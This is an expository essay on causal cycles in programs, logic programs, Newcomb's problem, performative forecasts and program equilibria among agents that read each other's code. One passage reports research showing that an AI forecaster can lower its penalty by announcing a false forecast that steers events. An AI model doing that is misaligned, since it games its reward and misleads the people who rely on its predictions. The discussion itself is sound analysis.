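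We need only one variable per program to predict the effect of rewriting g, and the graph is then a cycle. Predicting the effect of overriding a single call requires a variable for each call, which makes the graph a chain. The chain can also represent a rewrite, either as an intervention on all of g's calls at once or as a change to g's code, which is a common cause of those calls. But the chain needs many more variables than the cycle, and it may have solutions that no program could produce. Glymour draws a similar distinction between holding a variable fixed and shocking it once, but his applies to moments in time rather than calls.

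Many programs that call each other do halt, because each call has a smaller input than the last. For example:

- even(0) is true, and otherwise even(n) = odd(n − 1)
- odd(0) is false, and otherwise odd(n) = even(n − 1)

The programs "even" and "odd" call each other, but their individual calls do not form a cycle. Running even(4) leads to odd(3), even(2), odd(1) and finally even(0), which returns true without another call. Rewriting "odd" so that it always returns false makes both even(2) and even(4) false. Forcing only odd(3) to return false makes even(4) false but leaves even(2) true. So mutually recursive programs define a cyclic model when the interventions of interest replace whole programs, even if no call depends on itself.

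### Variables that change during a run

The same ambiguity arises without any recursion, when a program stores a value and later changes it. Icard defines an intervention on a program as setting a variable at the start and ignoring every later attempt to change it. In one example, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each help him if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. The program has four steps, and all its variables start at "no":

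1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not going, Bea intends to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not going, Cam intends to go.
3. Bea goes if she intends to.
4. Cam goes if he intends to.

If we put Alf in trouble, both neighbours go, because each checks before the other sets off. If we also fix "Bea goes" at "yes" from the start, Cam never forms the intention to go and stays at home. Composition fails because fixing Bea's action at the value it would have had anyway changes Cam's action. Under structural equations in which each neighbour goes if and only if the other does not, they could never both go.

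Icard draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second's final value while all other variables are held fixed. By this definition, the program has a cyclic graph even though it halts after four steps. Whether Bea goes affects Cam's intention, which affects whether Cam goes, which affects Bea's intention, which affects whether Bea goes.

We could restore composition by using separate variables for whether Bea is going when Cam looks and whether she goes later. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, think requiring this in every case is too strict, partly because we may not know a program's internal order. An image generator might draw clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. That is a good reason to study such conditionals, but it does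 not remove the ambiguity about when Bea goes, since sending her after Cam has looked would not keep him at home.

Ibeling and Icard use programs that detect interventions by trying to flip each variable and checking whether it changed. If a variable did not change, an intervention has fixed it, and the program can be written to respond in any way. To compare simulations with structural equations, *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* therefore considers only programs for which fixing a variable at its actual value has no effect.

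For Ibeling and Icard, a conditional is true if its consequent holds at the end of every halting run of the program altered by the intervention. If the altered program never halts, every conditional about it is true, including contradictory ones, as in Halpern's models without a solution. Restricting the logic to programs that always halt rules this out. No algorithm can decide in general whether a given program halts with a given result after an intervention. But deciding whether *some* program satisfies a set of conditionals is only NP-complete, because a suitable program can have a separate branch for each intervention in the conditionals.

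### Loops in causal rules

Logic programs consist of rules, such as "house 1 burns if house 2 burns". If fire would spread from either of two neighbouring houses to the other, the rules correspond to the equations f = g and g = f, where f and g represent whether house 1 and house 2 burn. In Alexander Bochman's causal calculus, every true statement needs a cause, and every cause must produce its effect. This allows both houses to burn even if nothing else set either of them alight, because each fire explains the other. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) objects that this explanation is circular.

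Rückschloß and Weitkämper's rule against circular support leaves only the *stable model*, in which neither house burns. They reject an infinite regress for the same reason, so giving each step its own variable would not make the fires acceptable.

The same choice can be interpreted in terms of time. Weitkämper (2026), in *Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes*, starts with every statement false and applies the rules repeatedly, in any order that keeps returning to every rule. If no rule contains "not", the process always ends in the stable model. Other starting points can lead to any solution of the equations. If both houses are burning at the start, they keep burning. If only one is burning and both are updated at the same time, they alternate forever, with one burning at each step. If we add a rule that a burning house keeps burning, both end up burning.

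This is the same least-fixed-point calculation, except that it starts from "false" instead of ⊥. Starting from "false" works for houses but not for programs, because a program that never returns has not returned false.

Vennekens and colleagues add probabilities to the rules and let each rule apply at most once. In their medical example, pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2, and angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3. An infection causes pneumonia with probability 0.4 or angina with probability 0.1. An infected patient therefore gets pneumonia with probability 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.43, and without an infection neither illness occurs. If no rule contains "not", the order in which the rules apply never affects the final probabilities.

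Rules with "not" can break these guarantees, because "not" is not monotone when false is ordered below true. Rückschloß and Weitkämper describe a farmer who sprays a field if it has pests. In hot weather, the pests remain unless the farmer sprays. Writing f for pests and g for spraying, this gives the loop f = not g, g = f.

| Account | f = g, g = f | f = not g, g = f |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | both true or both false | no solution |
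| Least fixed point with ⊥ | no output | no output |
| One variable per call | two solutions | two solutions |
| Bochman's causal calculus | both true or both false | no solution |
| Stable models | both false | no solution |
| CP-logic | both false | no outcome |

Under the stable-model account, the lack of a solution would imply that the weather cannot be hot unless the farmer avoids chemicals. Rückschloß and Weitkämper reject this conclusion. They prove that if no loop passes through a "not", every combination of outside facts has exactly one stable model, and interventions affect only what is downstream. With ⊥, the spraying and the pests in the loop get no value, but the weather can still be hot.

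In CP-logic, a rule cannot apply until the truth of its condition is settled, so the rules for spraying and pests wait for each other, much as f and g do. Vennekens and colleagues recommend handling such loops by adding times to the model. The farmer could then spray today because of yesterday's pests, and the spraying could leave the field free of pests tomorrow.

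## Is an agent that faces its own predictor part of a causal cycle?

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice and act on the forecast before the agent chooses. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of earlier cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

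*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what we should expect on learning that the agent has performed it. Taking one box is worth $990,000 by this standard, and taking both is worth $11,000. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by its effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case.

Let F be 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and let A be 1 if the agent takes only that box and 0 if the agent takes both. A perfect predictor guarantees F = A. If we treat this as the structural equation for F, an arrow runs from the act to an earlier event, and do(A = 0) empties the box. That arrow alone doesn't make a cycle, because the agent cannot see into the box and so cannot respond to its contents.

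### When the agent can see the prediction

Now make both boxes transparent. The agent's decision rule gives A as a function of F, and there are four possible rules:

| Decision rule | Equation for A | Solutions when F = A |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | A = 1 | box full, agent takes one |
| Always take both | A = 0 | box empty, agent takes both |
| Take one box if it is full, otherwise both | A = F | either of the above |
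| Take one box if it is empty, otherwise both | A = 1 − F | none |

The last two rows have the same equations as the two time-travel circuits, the plain wire and the NOT gate. But this predictor uses ordinary evidence, and an agent can look into the box and do the opposite of the prediction. The prediction is then wrong, so F = A cannot hold for every agent.

The problem remains if the predictor occasionally errs. Suppose it errs in 1% of cases, whatever the agent does, so that F = 1 − A in those cases. If the agent takes one box only when that box is empty, the equations have no solution in 99% of cases and two solutions in the other 1%. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this difficulty doesn't depend on any causal assumption. An agent with this rule makes the prediction wrong every time, so the predictor cannot be 99% accurate about that agent.

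### Predicting the decision rule

Christopher Meacham dealt with the problem by stipulating that agents are not allowed to follow such rules. Gary Drescher, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, instead changed the predictor's task so that it fills the box if and only if the agent would take only that box *on seeing that it is full*. MacDermott and colleagues turn this into the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on the act.

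We can represent an agent that faces its own predictor with a mechanised graph, as Hammond and colleagues do for games. The agent's decision rule has one arrow to the prediction and another to the act. If the agent can see the prediction, a further arrow runs from the prediction to the act. The graph is acyclic, so we can combine any method of predicting from the rule with any way of responding to the prediction.

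Let r(1) be what the rule prescribes when the box is full, and r(0) what it prescribes when the box is empty. For each rule, the equations F = r(1) and A = r(F) have exactly one solution. The same is true of F = r(0) and A = r(F), which describe a predictor who considers what the agent would do if it saw an empty box.

| Decision rule | Outcome if F = r(1) | Outcome if F = r(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
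| Always take both | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| Take one box if it is full | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| Take one box if it is empty | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |

The remedy works by changing what the predictor predicts. With F = r(1), an agent who takes one box only when that box is empty finds it empty and takes it. The predictor is right about how this agent would treat a full box, but F = A is still false. The agent's rule earns nothing in this version and the most in the other, so avoiding a cycle is not enough reason for a modeller to choose between them.

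### What does a choice change?

In the original problem, with an opaque box, causal decision theorists usually explain the predictor's success by a common cause. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory but not from the act, because the prediction comes first. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor who relies on the categories people belong to. It compares the problem to the *smoking lesion*, an imaginary condition that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, although smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would not remove the lesion, and likewise, leaving the second box behind would not fill the first. The paper concludes that the agent should take both boxes, and suggests that this is harder to accept in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking lesion partly because the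 common cause may be obscure.

On this account, do(A = 0) cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act and leaves the contents of the box unchanged. We could measure the effect by assigning acts at random to similar agents, but MacDermott and colleagues add that the predictor must be unable to foresee the assignments. Changing an agent's decision theory before the prediction is a different intervention, which can also change what is in the box.

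Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* uses a similar graph. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the output of the agent's decision algorithm has arrows to both the prediction and the act. The agent evaluates a choice by changing that output, which also changes the prediction, so the theory recommends taking one box.

Functional decision theory also recommends taking only the one box when the agent can see that it is full. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, because the million is already in view. But an accurate predictor expects this and usually leaves the box empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that these agents gain $11,000 on average. If they could commit in advance to taking only the one box when it is full, they would average $990,010.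 An agent following functional decision theory gets the same average without a commitment, because it compares whole decision rules without first conditioning on what it sees.

Causal and functional decision theorists can agree about the effect of do(A = 0). If a bystander forced the agent to take both boxes and the predictor had not foreseen it, a full box would stay full. They disagree about whether making a choice is like this intervention or like changing the output of the agent's algorithm everywhere it runs.

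In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent should defect if it thinks of its choice as changing only what its own copy does, but cooperate if it thinks of its choice as changing what the code does in both copies.

The second way of thinking is clear enough when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but harder to apply otherwise. An algorithm that returns "take both" could not have returned anything else from the same inputs, so functional decision theory requires working out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to do this, and suggests considering an ordinary possibility instead, such as "I am the kind of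 agent who takes one box." Arbital acknowledges that there is no general method for building causal models that include logical facts. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of logical interventions from observation or experiment. Without such a method, when a predictor uses a rough model of the agent instead of a copy, the theory does not determine which parts of the predictor's reasoning would change if the agent's algorithm returned something else.

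A third possibility is *mutual causation*, in which each twin's rule causes the other's. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote but model the situation from one twin's point of view, with a single arrow to the other. Leslie (1991) defends a related idea. He imagines a universe in two matching halves, where he can kill a bird in the other half just by throwing a stone in his own, because his double will do the same. He calls this "quasi-causing" and accepts that it is not true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done.

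If the twins' rules, X and Y, caused each other, the equations would be X = Y and Y = X, and setting either rule to "cooperate" would set the other to "cooperate" too. But tampering with one twin's memory would not change the other twin. Both would change only if someone altered the source code before it was copied, and that code is a common cause. The same test counts against mutual causation in Newcomb's problem, because secretly emptying the opaque box would not make the agent take the other box too.

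We can also say that the box would have been empty if the agent had taken both, without meaning that the act would have emptied it. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) distinguishes imagining a different choice with the past held fixed from imagining one with the accuracy of the prediction held fixed and the past allowed to differ. The second treats F = A as a constraint, much like the one that relates Celsius to Fahrenheit.

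The table shows what each account implies for an agent who would otherwise take one box and find it full. Both interventions come after the prediction, and the agent cannot see the box.

| Account | do(agent takes both) | do(box is empty) | What the agent's own choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | box stays full | agent still takes one | only the act |
| Shared computation | box stays full | agent still takes one | the algorithm's output, and so the act and the prediction |
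| Mutual causation | box becomes empty | agent takes both | the act, and through it the prediction |

### Is the problem paradoxical?

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, rejects the search for a causal structure. He argues that the problem has no right answer because it contains a hidden self-reference, which he sets out in two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
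- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which Slezak compares to the Liar paradox, a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. He thinks the problem's terms are clear but lead to a contradiction. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (Slezak, 2006) lists Roy Sorensen, Graham Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson among others who hold that neither choice is right.

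The two statements are the equations A = 1 − F and F = A, which form the only row of the four-rule table without a solution. But the original problem doesn't require the agent to defy the prediction. An agent who takes both boxes because this adds $1,000 in either case follows the rule A = 0, which is consistent with an accurate prediction. Slezak's diagnosis therefore fits a defiant agent in front of transparent boxes better than it fits Newcomb's problem.

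Slezak also argues against a common cause of the prediction and the choice. If the predictor scans a brain state that precedes the decision, he says, the agent might still decide differently, and if the state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the prediction. But an earlier state can determine a later decision without being identical to it. In an experiment that Slezak himself proposes, electrodes on the scalp detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The early brain activity would then be a common cause of the box's contents and the choice.

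Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a rule that limits self-reference in deliberation. An agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act, but not to the fact of choosing it, unless the agent wants to signal something to someone else. In his example, Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. Cassandra, who has an excellent record, warns her against it but predicts that she will lend the money anyway. Eve combines Cassandra's probabilities with her own, and gives Cassandra more weight when her predictions come true.

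With a weight of 0.8 for Cassandra, the expected value of lending is −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify the prediction and lower the weight to 0.7. The expected value would then be 0.36, so she should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise the weight above 0.8, so she should refuse. Gaifman breaks this loop by excluding the prediction about Eve's choice from her deliberation. She cannot use Cassandra's advice to decide and also use the decision to assess Cassandra, so she keeps the weight at 0.8 and refuses.

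This is a sensible rule for Eve, because her choice affects only what she learns about Cassandra's skill. Newcomb's problem is harder. Gaifman calls the perfect predictor an "obvious but redundant cycle", since the choice would be just as puzzling without one if one-boxers found the million in repeated trials. His rule forbids agents to treat their choices as evidence about things those choices have no bearing on. But the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about whether the choice has a bearing on the box, so the rule alone cannot settle the problem.

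### When the agent can inspect the predictor

Making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule removes the cycle only if the rule does not depend on the predictor. If the agent can read the predictor's program before choosing a rule, the rule depends on the program. The program also depends on the rule, so the cycle returns, now between the rule and the program instead of between the decision and the prediction.

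We could apply the same remedy again and let the prediction depend on the agent's general way of responding to predictors' programs. But if the agent responds by running the predictor's program, and that program works by running the agent's, neither run ever finishes. A comment on the forum post *Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite. This brings back the equations F = A and A = 1 − F, even though the agent never sees into the box.

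Even an agent that only wants money can end up with less of it by inspecting the predictor. In the *agent simulates predictor* problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes this with an agent and a predictor that both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and leaves the box empty if it finds none.

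Each side uses one of two sets of axioms: Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, or the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. The outcome depends on who has which axioms and who can search for longer:

| Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| long search, arithmetic | short search, set theory | agent takes both, box empty, $1,000 |
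| short search, set theory | long search, arithmetic | agent takes one, box full, $1,000,000 |

In the top row, the agent searches long enough to find out whether the box is full. It can then prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. It takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this with its stronger axioms, so it leaves the box empty.

In the bottom row, the agent cannot complete the predictor's search, but it can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that the agent will. It can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it cannot prove that any act yields more. So it takes one box, and the predictor finds a proof of this and fills the box.

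Both pairs of programs halt with a single outcome and a correct prediction, so mutual prediction need not lead to a paradox or an endless regress. The agent with more computing power earns $999,000 less because it works out the prediction and then treats it as fixed. A commenter on the post notes that this agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that taking both boxes is arguably right for an agent without that assurance. This may excuse its reasoning, but the predictor is reliable, and an agent that trusted it would have earned more.

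### Agents that defy predictions

Philosophers discussed defiant agents before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) considers an agent who cares more about falsifying a prediction than about any difference between the options. The agent knows all the predictor's information and can calculate what follows from it before choosing. If this information implied that the agent would choose a certain option, the agent would work this out and choose another, making the prediction false. The information must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all. Scriven concludes that some behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if exact laws can explain it afterwards.

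Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, find a hidden premise in this argument, that both the predictor and the agent can finish their calculations. How much each must calculate depends on how much the other calculates. In the simplest case, each has to go through all the other's steps and then take at least one more. If the predictor takes p steps and the agent takes a steps, we need both p > a and a > p, which is impossible.

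An agent and its predictor may not both be able to finish their calculations against each other, even if every agent has some predictor with enough computing power to predict it and every predictor has some agent with enough to escape it. If only the predictor finishes, the agent never learns the prediction and cannot defy it, and if only the agent finishes, the predictor has to guess. Lewis and Richardson add that removing the limit on the agent's calculations would not rescue the argument, because an equally unlimited predictor would keep both calculating forever.

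Their reply refutes Scriven's claim that some agents escape every possible predictor, but his argument still works against a particular predictor that the agent can outcompute. Suppose the agent with the long search from the proof-based problem is programmed to do the opposite of what the predictor predicts. If the predictor proved that the agent would take one box, it would fill the box and the agent would take both, and if it proved that the agent would take both, the agent would take one. So if the predictor's axioms are sound, it finds no proof and leaves the box empty by default. The agent and predictor still produce a definite outcome, but the box's contents no longer reflect a prediction.

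### Forecasts that stay true once announced

A forecaster who addresses the public faces a milder version of the problem, because most people react to a forecast without trying to defeat it. In 1954, Herbert Simon studied this case for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani studied it for markets in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises their shared approach in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If announcing P leads to the outcome R(P), a public forecast is correct when P = R(P), so P must be a fixed point of R. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous and the possible values form a closed, bounded interval.

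For example, suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote without a forecast, but would win (80 − 0.5P)% if a forecast of P% were announced. Announcing 55% would reduce the result to 52.5%. Announcing about 53.3% would be correct, because 80 − 0.5 × 53.3 is also about 53.3.

The forecast affects the vote, but the vote does not affect the forecast that came before it. The loop comes from requiring the forecast to be right, as with two firms that choose their quantities at the same time. The intervention do(P = 55) means announcing a forecast of 55%, whether or not it proves correct.

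Scriven objects that real voters may not respond continuously. Suppose the candidate would get 55% of the vote, but supporters who make up ten percentage points of it switch sides if a forecast shows the candidate winning. A forecast of 50% or less then leads to a result of 55%, and a higher forecast leads to 45%, so no forecast is correct. If only three points switched, a forecast of 52% would be correct. The forum commenter's probabilistic version of the defiant agent has the same kind of jump. This agent performs an act if and only if the predictor gives the act a probability below 50%, so no stated probability can match what the agent does.

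Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the announcement, since each level of belief leads to a different correct forecast. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) proves that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

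*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* concludes, more optimistically, that accurate prediction is always possible and computationally efficient, however forecasts influence events. Accuracy here means *outcome indistinguishability*, which requires only that chosen statistical tests cannot distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. Forecasts can meet this weaker standard even when the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. In the election where ten points' worth of supporters might switch, a forecaster who announces 50% or 50.1% with equal probability is off by about five points each time, but the average forecast and the average result are both about 50%.

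A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may not aim for a fixed point. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* considers AI systems whose forecasts influence events. A *proper scoring rule* rewards honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do influence events, a forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, and the penalty is the squared error. The only correct forecast is the fixed point, 0.75, which has an expected penalty of about 0.19. Announcing 1 raises the actual probability to 0.9 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.10, so the false forecast scores better.

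## How do programs that model each other reach an answer?

Suppose two programs must each cooperate or defect, and each follows the rule "I cooperate if you do". If 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect, this gives the equations A = B and B = A. The equations hold if both programs cooperate or if both defect, but programs that simply run each other never finish. Researchers have found ways to get an answer by stopping the simulation at random, searching for a proof, or consulting an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. These methods do not always select the same solution.

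The usual setting is a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, describes a version in which each player either takes 1 or gives the other player 3. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, but defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff. The players are the people who submit the programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

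Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can do better by switching to a different program. But if one player's program contains an extra space, both programs defect. CliqueBot avoids the loop because it doesn't predict what the other program will do.

### Stopping the simulation at random

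Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. If two such programs cooperate with probabilities p and q, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

q = ε + (1 − ε)p

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p − q = −(1 − ε)(p − q), so p = q. Substituting this into the first equation gives εp = ε. For any ε above 0, the only solution is p = q = 1, and the equations define a contraction with κ = 1 − ε. If ε is 0, any value shared by p and q is a solution.

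Following a single run gives the same answer. Each program simulates the other until one of them cooperates without running a simulation, and then every program in the chain copies that choice. Because each one stops the chain with probability ε, the chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 20 if ε = 0.05. A smaller ε makes the chain longer but doesn't change the outcome, which depends on the action at the random stop. If the programs defected there instead, the only solution would be p = q = 0.

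*Robust program equilibrium* compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who submits a program that always defects usually gets 1, but gets 4 in the 5% of cases where the other program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The average is 1.15, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

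### Simulating more than one opponent

With three players, a program might simulate both of the others and cooperate only if both cooperate. If all three do this, the equation becomes p = ε + (1 − ε)p², which has two solutions, p = 1 and p = ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when ε is below 1/2, such a program halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, this bound is 1/19. Each program then starts 1.9 further simulations on average, so the simulations usually multiply forever. The programs that halt cooperate, so the probability of cooperation is 1/19, the least fixed point, rather than 1.

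Cooper and colleagues avoid this explosion by giving each program a list of random numbers. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs in those rounds, giving them shortened lists so that they have fewer rounds to simulate and the nesting has to end. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

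If all the programs share one list, they can sustain almost any outcome that a repeated game can. Cooper and colleagues prove that any achievable combination of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

Without a shared list, this result fails for some games. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a number so far down its list that all the simulated copies of it in a given run choose alike. Each of the other programs then detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and Pirate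 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, Pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Either way, Pirate 1 gets more than the 10 pieces it would get if all cooperated.

With a shared list, the other two programs run the same simulations and can respond together. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without a shared list. This problem does not arise if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. Exactly which outcomes are possible in other games remains open.

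### Watching the same simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game before they choose. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of themselves, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that another simulation won't start, so the nesting eventually ends. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

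With a single simulation and no further nesting, agents would defect, because after watching it they would know that they were real and that nobody would respond to their choice. With nesting, an agent cannot tell whether it is real, and its chance of being real is 1% however many simulations it has watched.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. If a real agent defects, it gains 1. If a simulated agent defects, the agents watching it will defect, and its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. The expected gain from defecting is 0.01 and the expected loss is 1.98, so an agent should cooperate. This assumes that the agent cares only about real payoffs and cannot tell whether it is simulated.

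Kovarik and colleagues prove that joint simulation is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real choice comes last. As in repeated games, cooperation is possible in equilibrium but not guaranteed, because many other outcomes are also possible, including unfair ones and mutual defection.

### Searching for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. If there is no proof that either cooperates, both defect, which seems consistent with there being no proof.

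Löb's theorem rules this out. Let P be any statement that Peano arithmetic can express. The theorem says that if arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. One might expect arithmetic to prove that conditional for every P, but it can do so only when it can prove P itself. The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's methods allow us to construct one.
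2. If S is provable, arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, arithmetic proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It can therefore prove "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S.
4. Arithmetic has now proved S, so it can also prove that S is provable. P follows.

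For two FairBots, let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Arithmetic can derive this from the source code, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The two equations are now A = "B is provable" and B = "A is provable", instead of A = B and B = A. Barasz and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem from provability logic: if variables occur on the right-hand side only inside claims about provability, any two solutions are provably equivalent. The plain equations don't meet this condition, and they allow both answers.

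Proof search also gives an answer when the plain equations have no solution. Suppose A cooperates unless it can prove that B cooperates, while B is a FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that A cooperates. Without the references to proof, the equations are A = 1 − B and B = A, which contradict each other. With them, B can prove that A cooperates only by proving that B's cooperation is unprovable. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement is unprovable would prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so B defects. Because B does not cooperate, A finds no proof that it does, and so A cooperates.

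A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs up to a maximum length. Two such FairBots defect against each other if the limit is too short for any proof, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate once it is long enough. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), FairBots also cooperate with Oesterheld's randomly stopping program.

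### The answer depends on what the programs try to prove

Löb's theorem applies whether the outcome is good or bad. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. If two programs each choose A when they can prove that the other chooses A, and B otherwise, both will choose A, even if A is defection.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry as a method of proof. It compares DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. Two DupocBots cooperate when the limit is high enough, so two CupodBots with the same limit defect.

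Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the two programs must choose opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof that the defector cooperates, which is false. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on their proof searches. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in the proof-checking language Lean, and it settles a problem that had been open since 2022.

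If we leave out the references to proof, each program copies the other, and the equations are again A = B and B = A. The actual outcome does not solve these equations, because DupocBot defects while its opponent cooperates. DupocBot defects because it cannot find a proof that its opponent cooperates.

### Asking a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program returns 1 with probability above a threshold t. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above t and no if it is below t. If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may answer at random. Separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same.

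Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so x would be 1 and 1 − x would be 0, which is a contradiction. Assuming that 1 − x is below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, and Deutsch's model gives the same value for a NOT gate in a time loop.

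This is a fixed point, but it does not accurately predict each act. If a predictor makes its own call to the oracle about this program, the prediction and the act are independent coin flips, so the predictor is right half the time.

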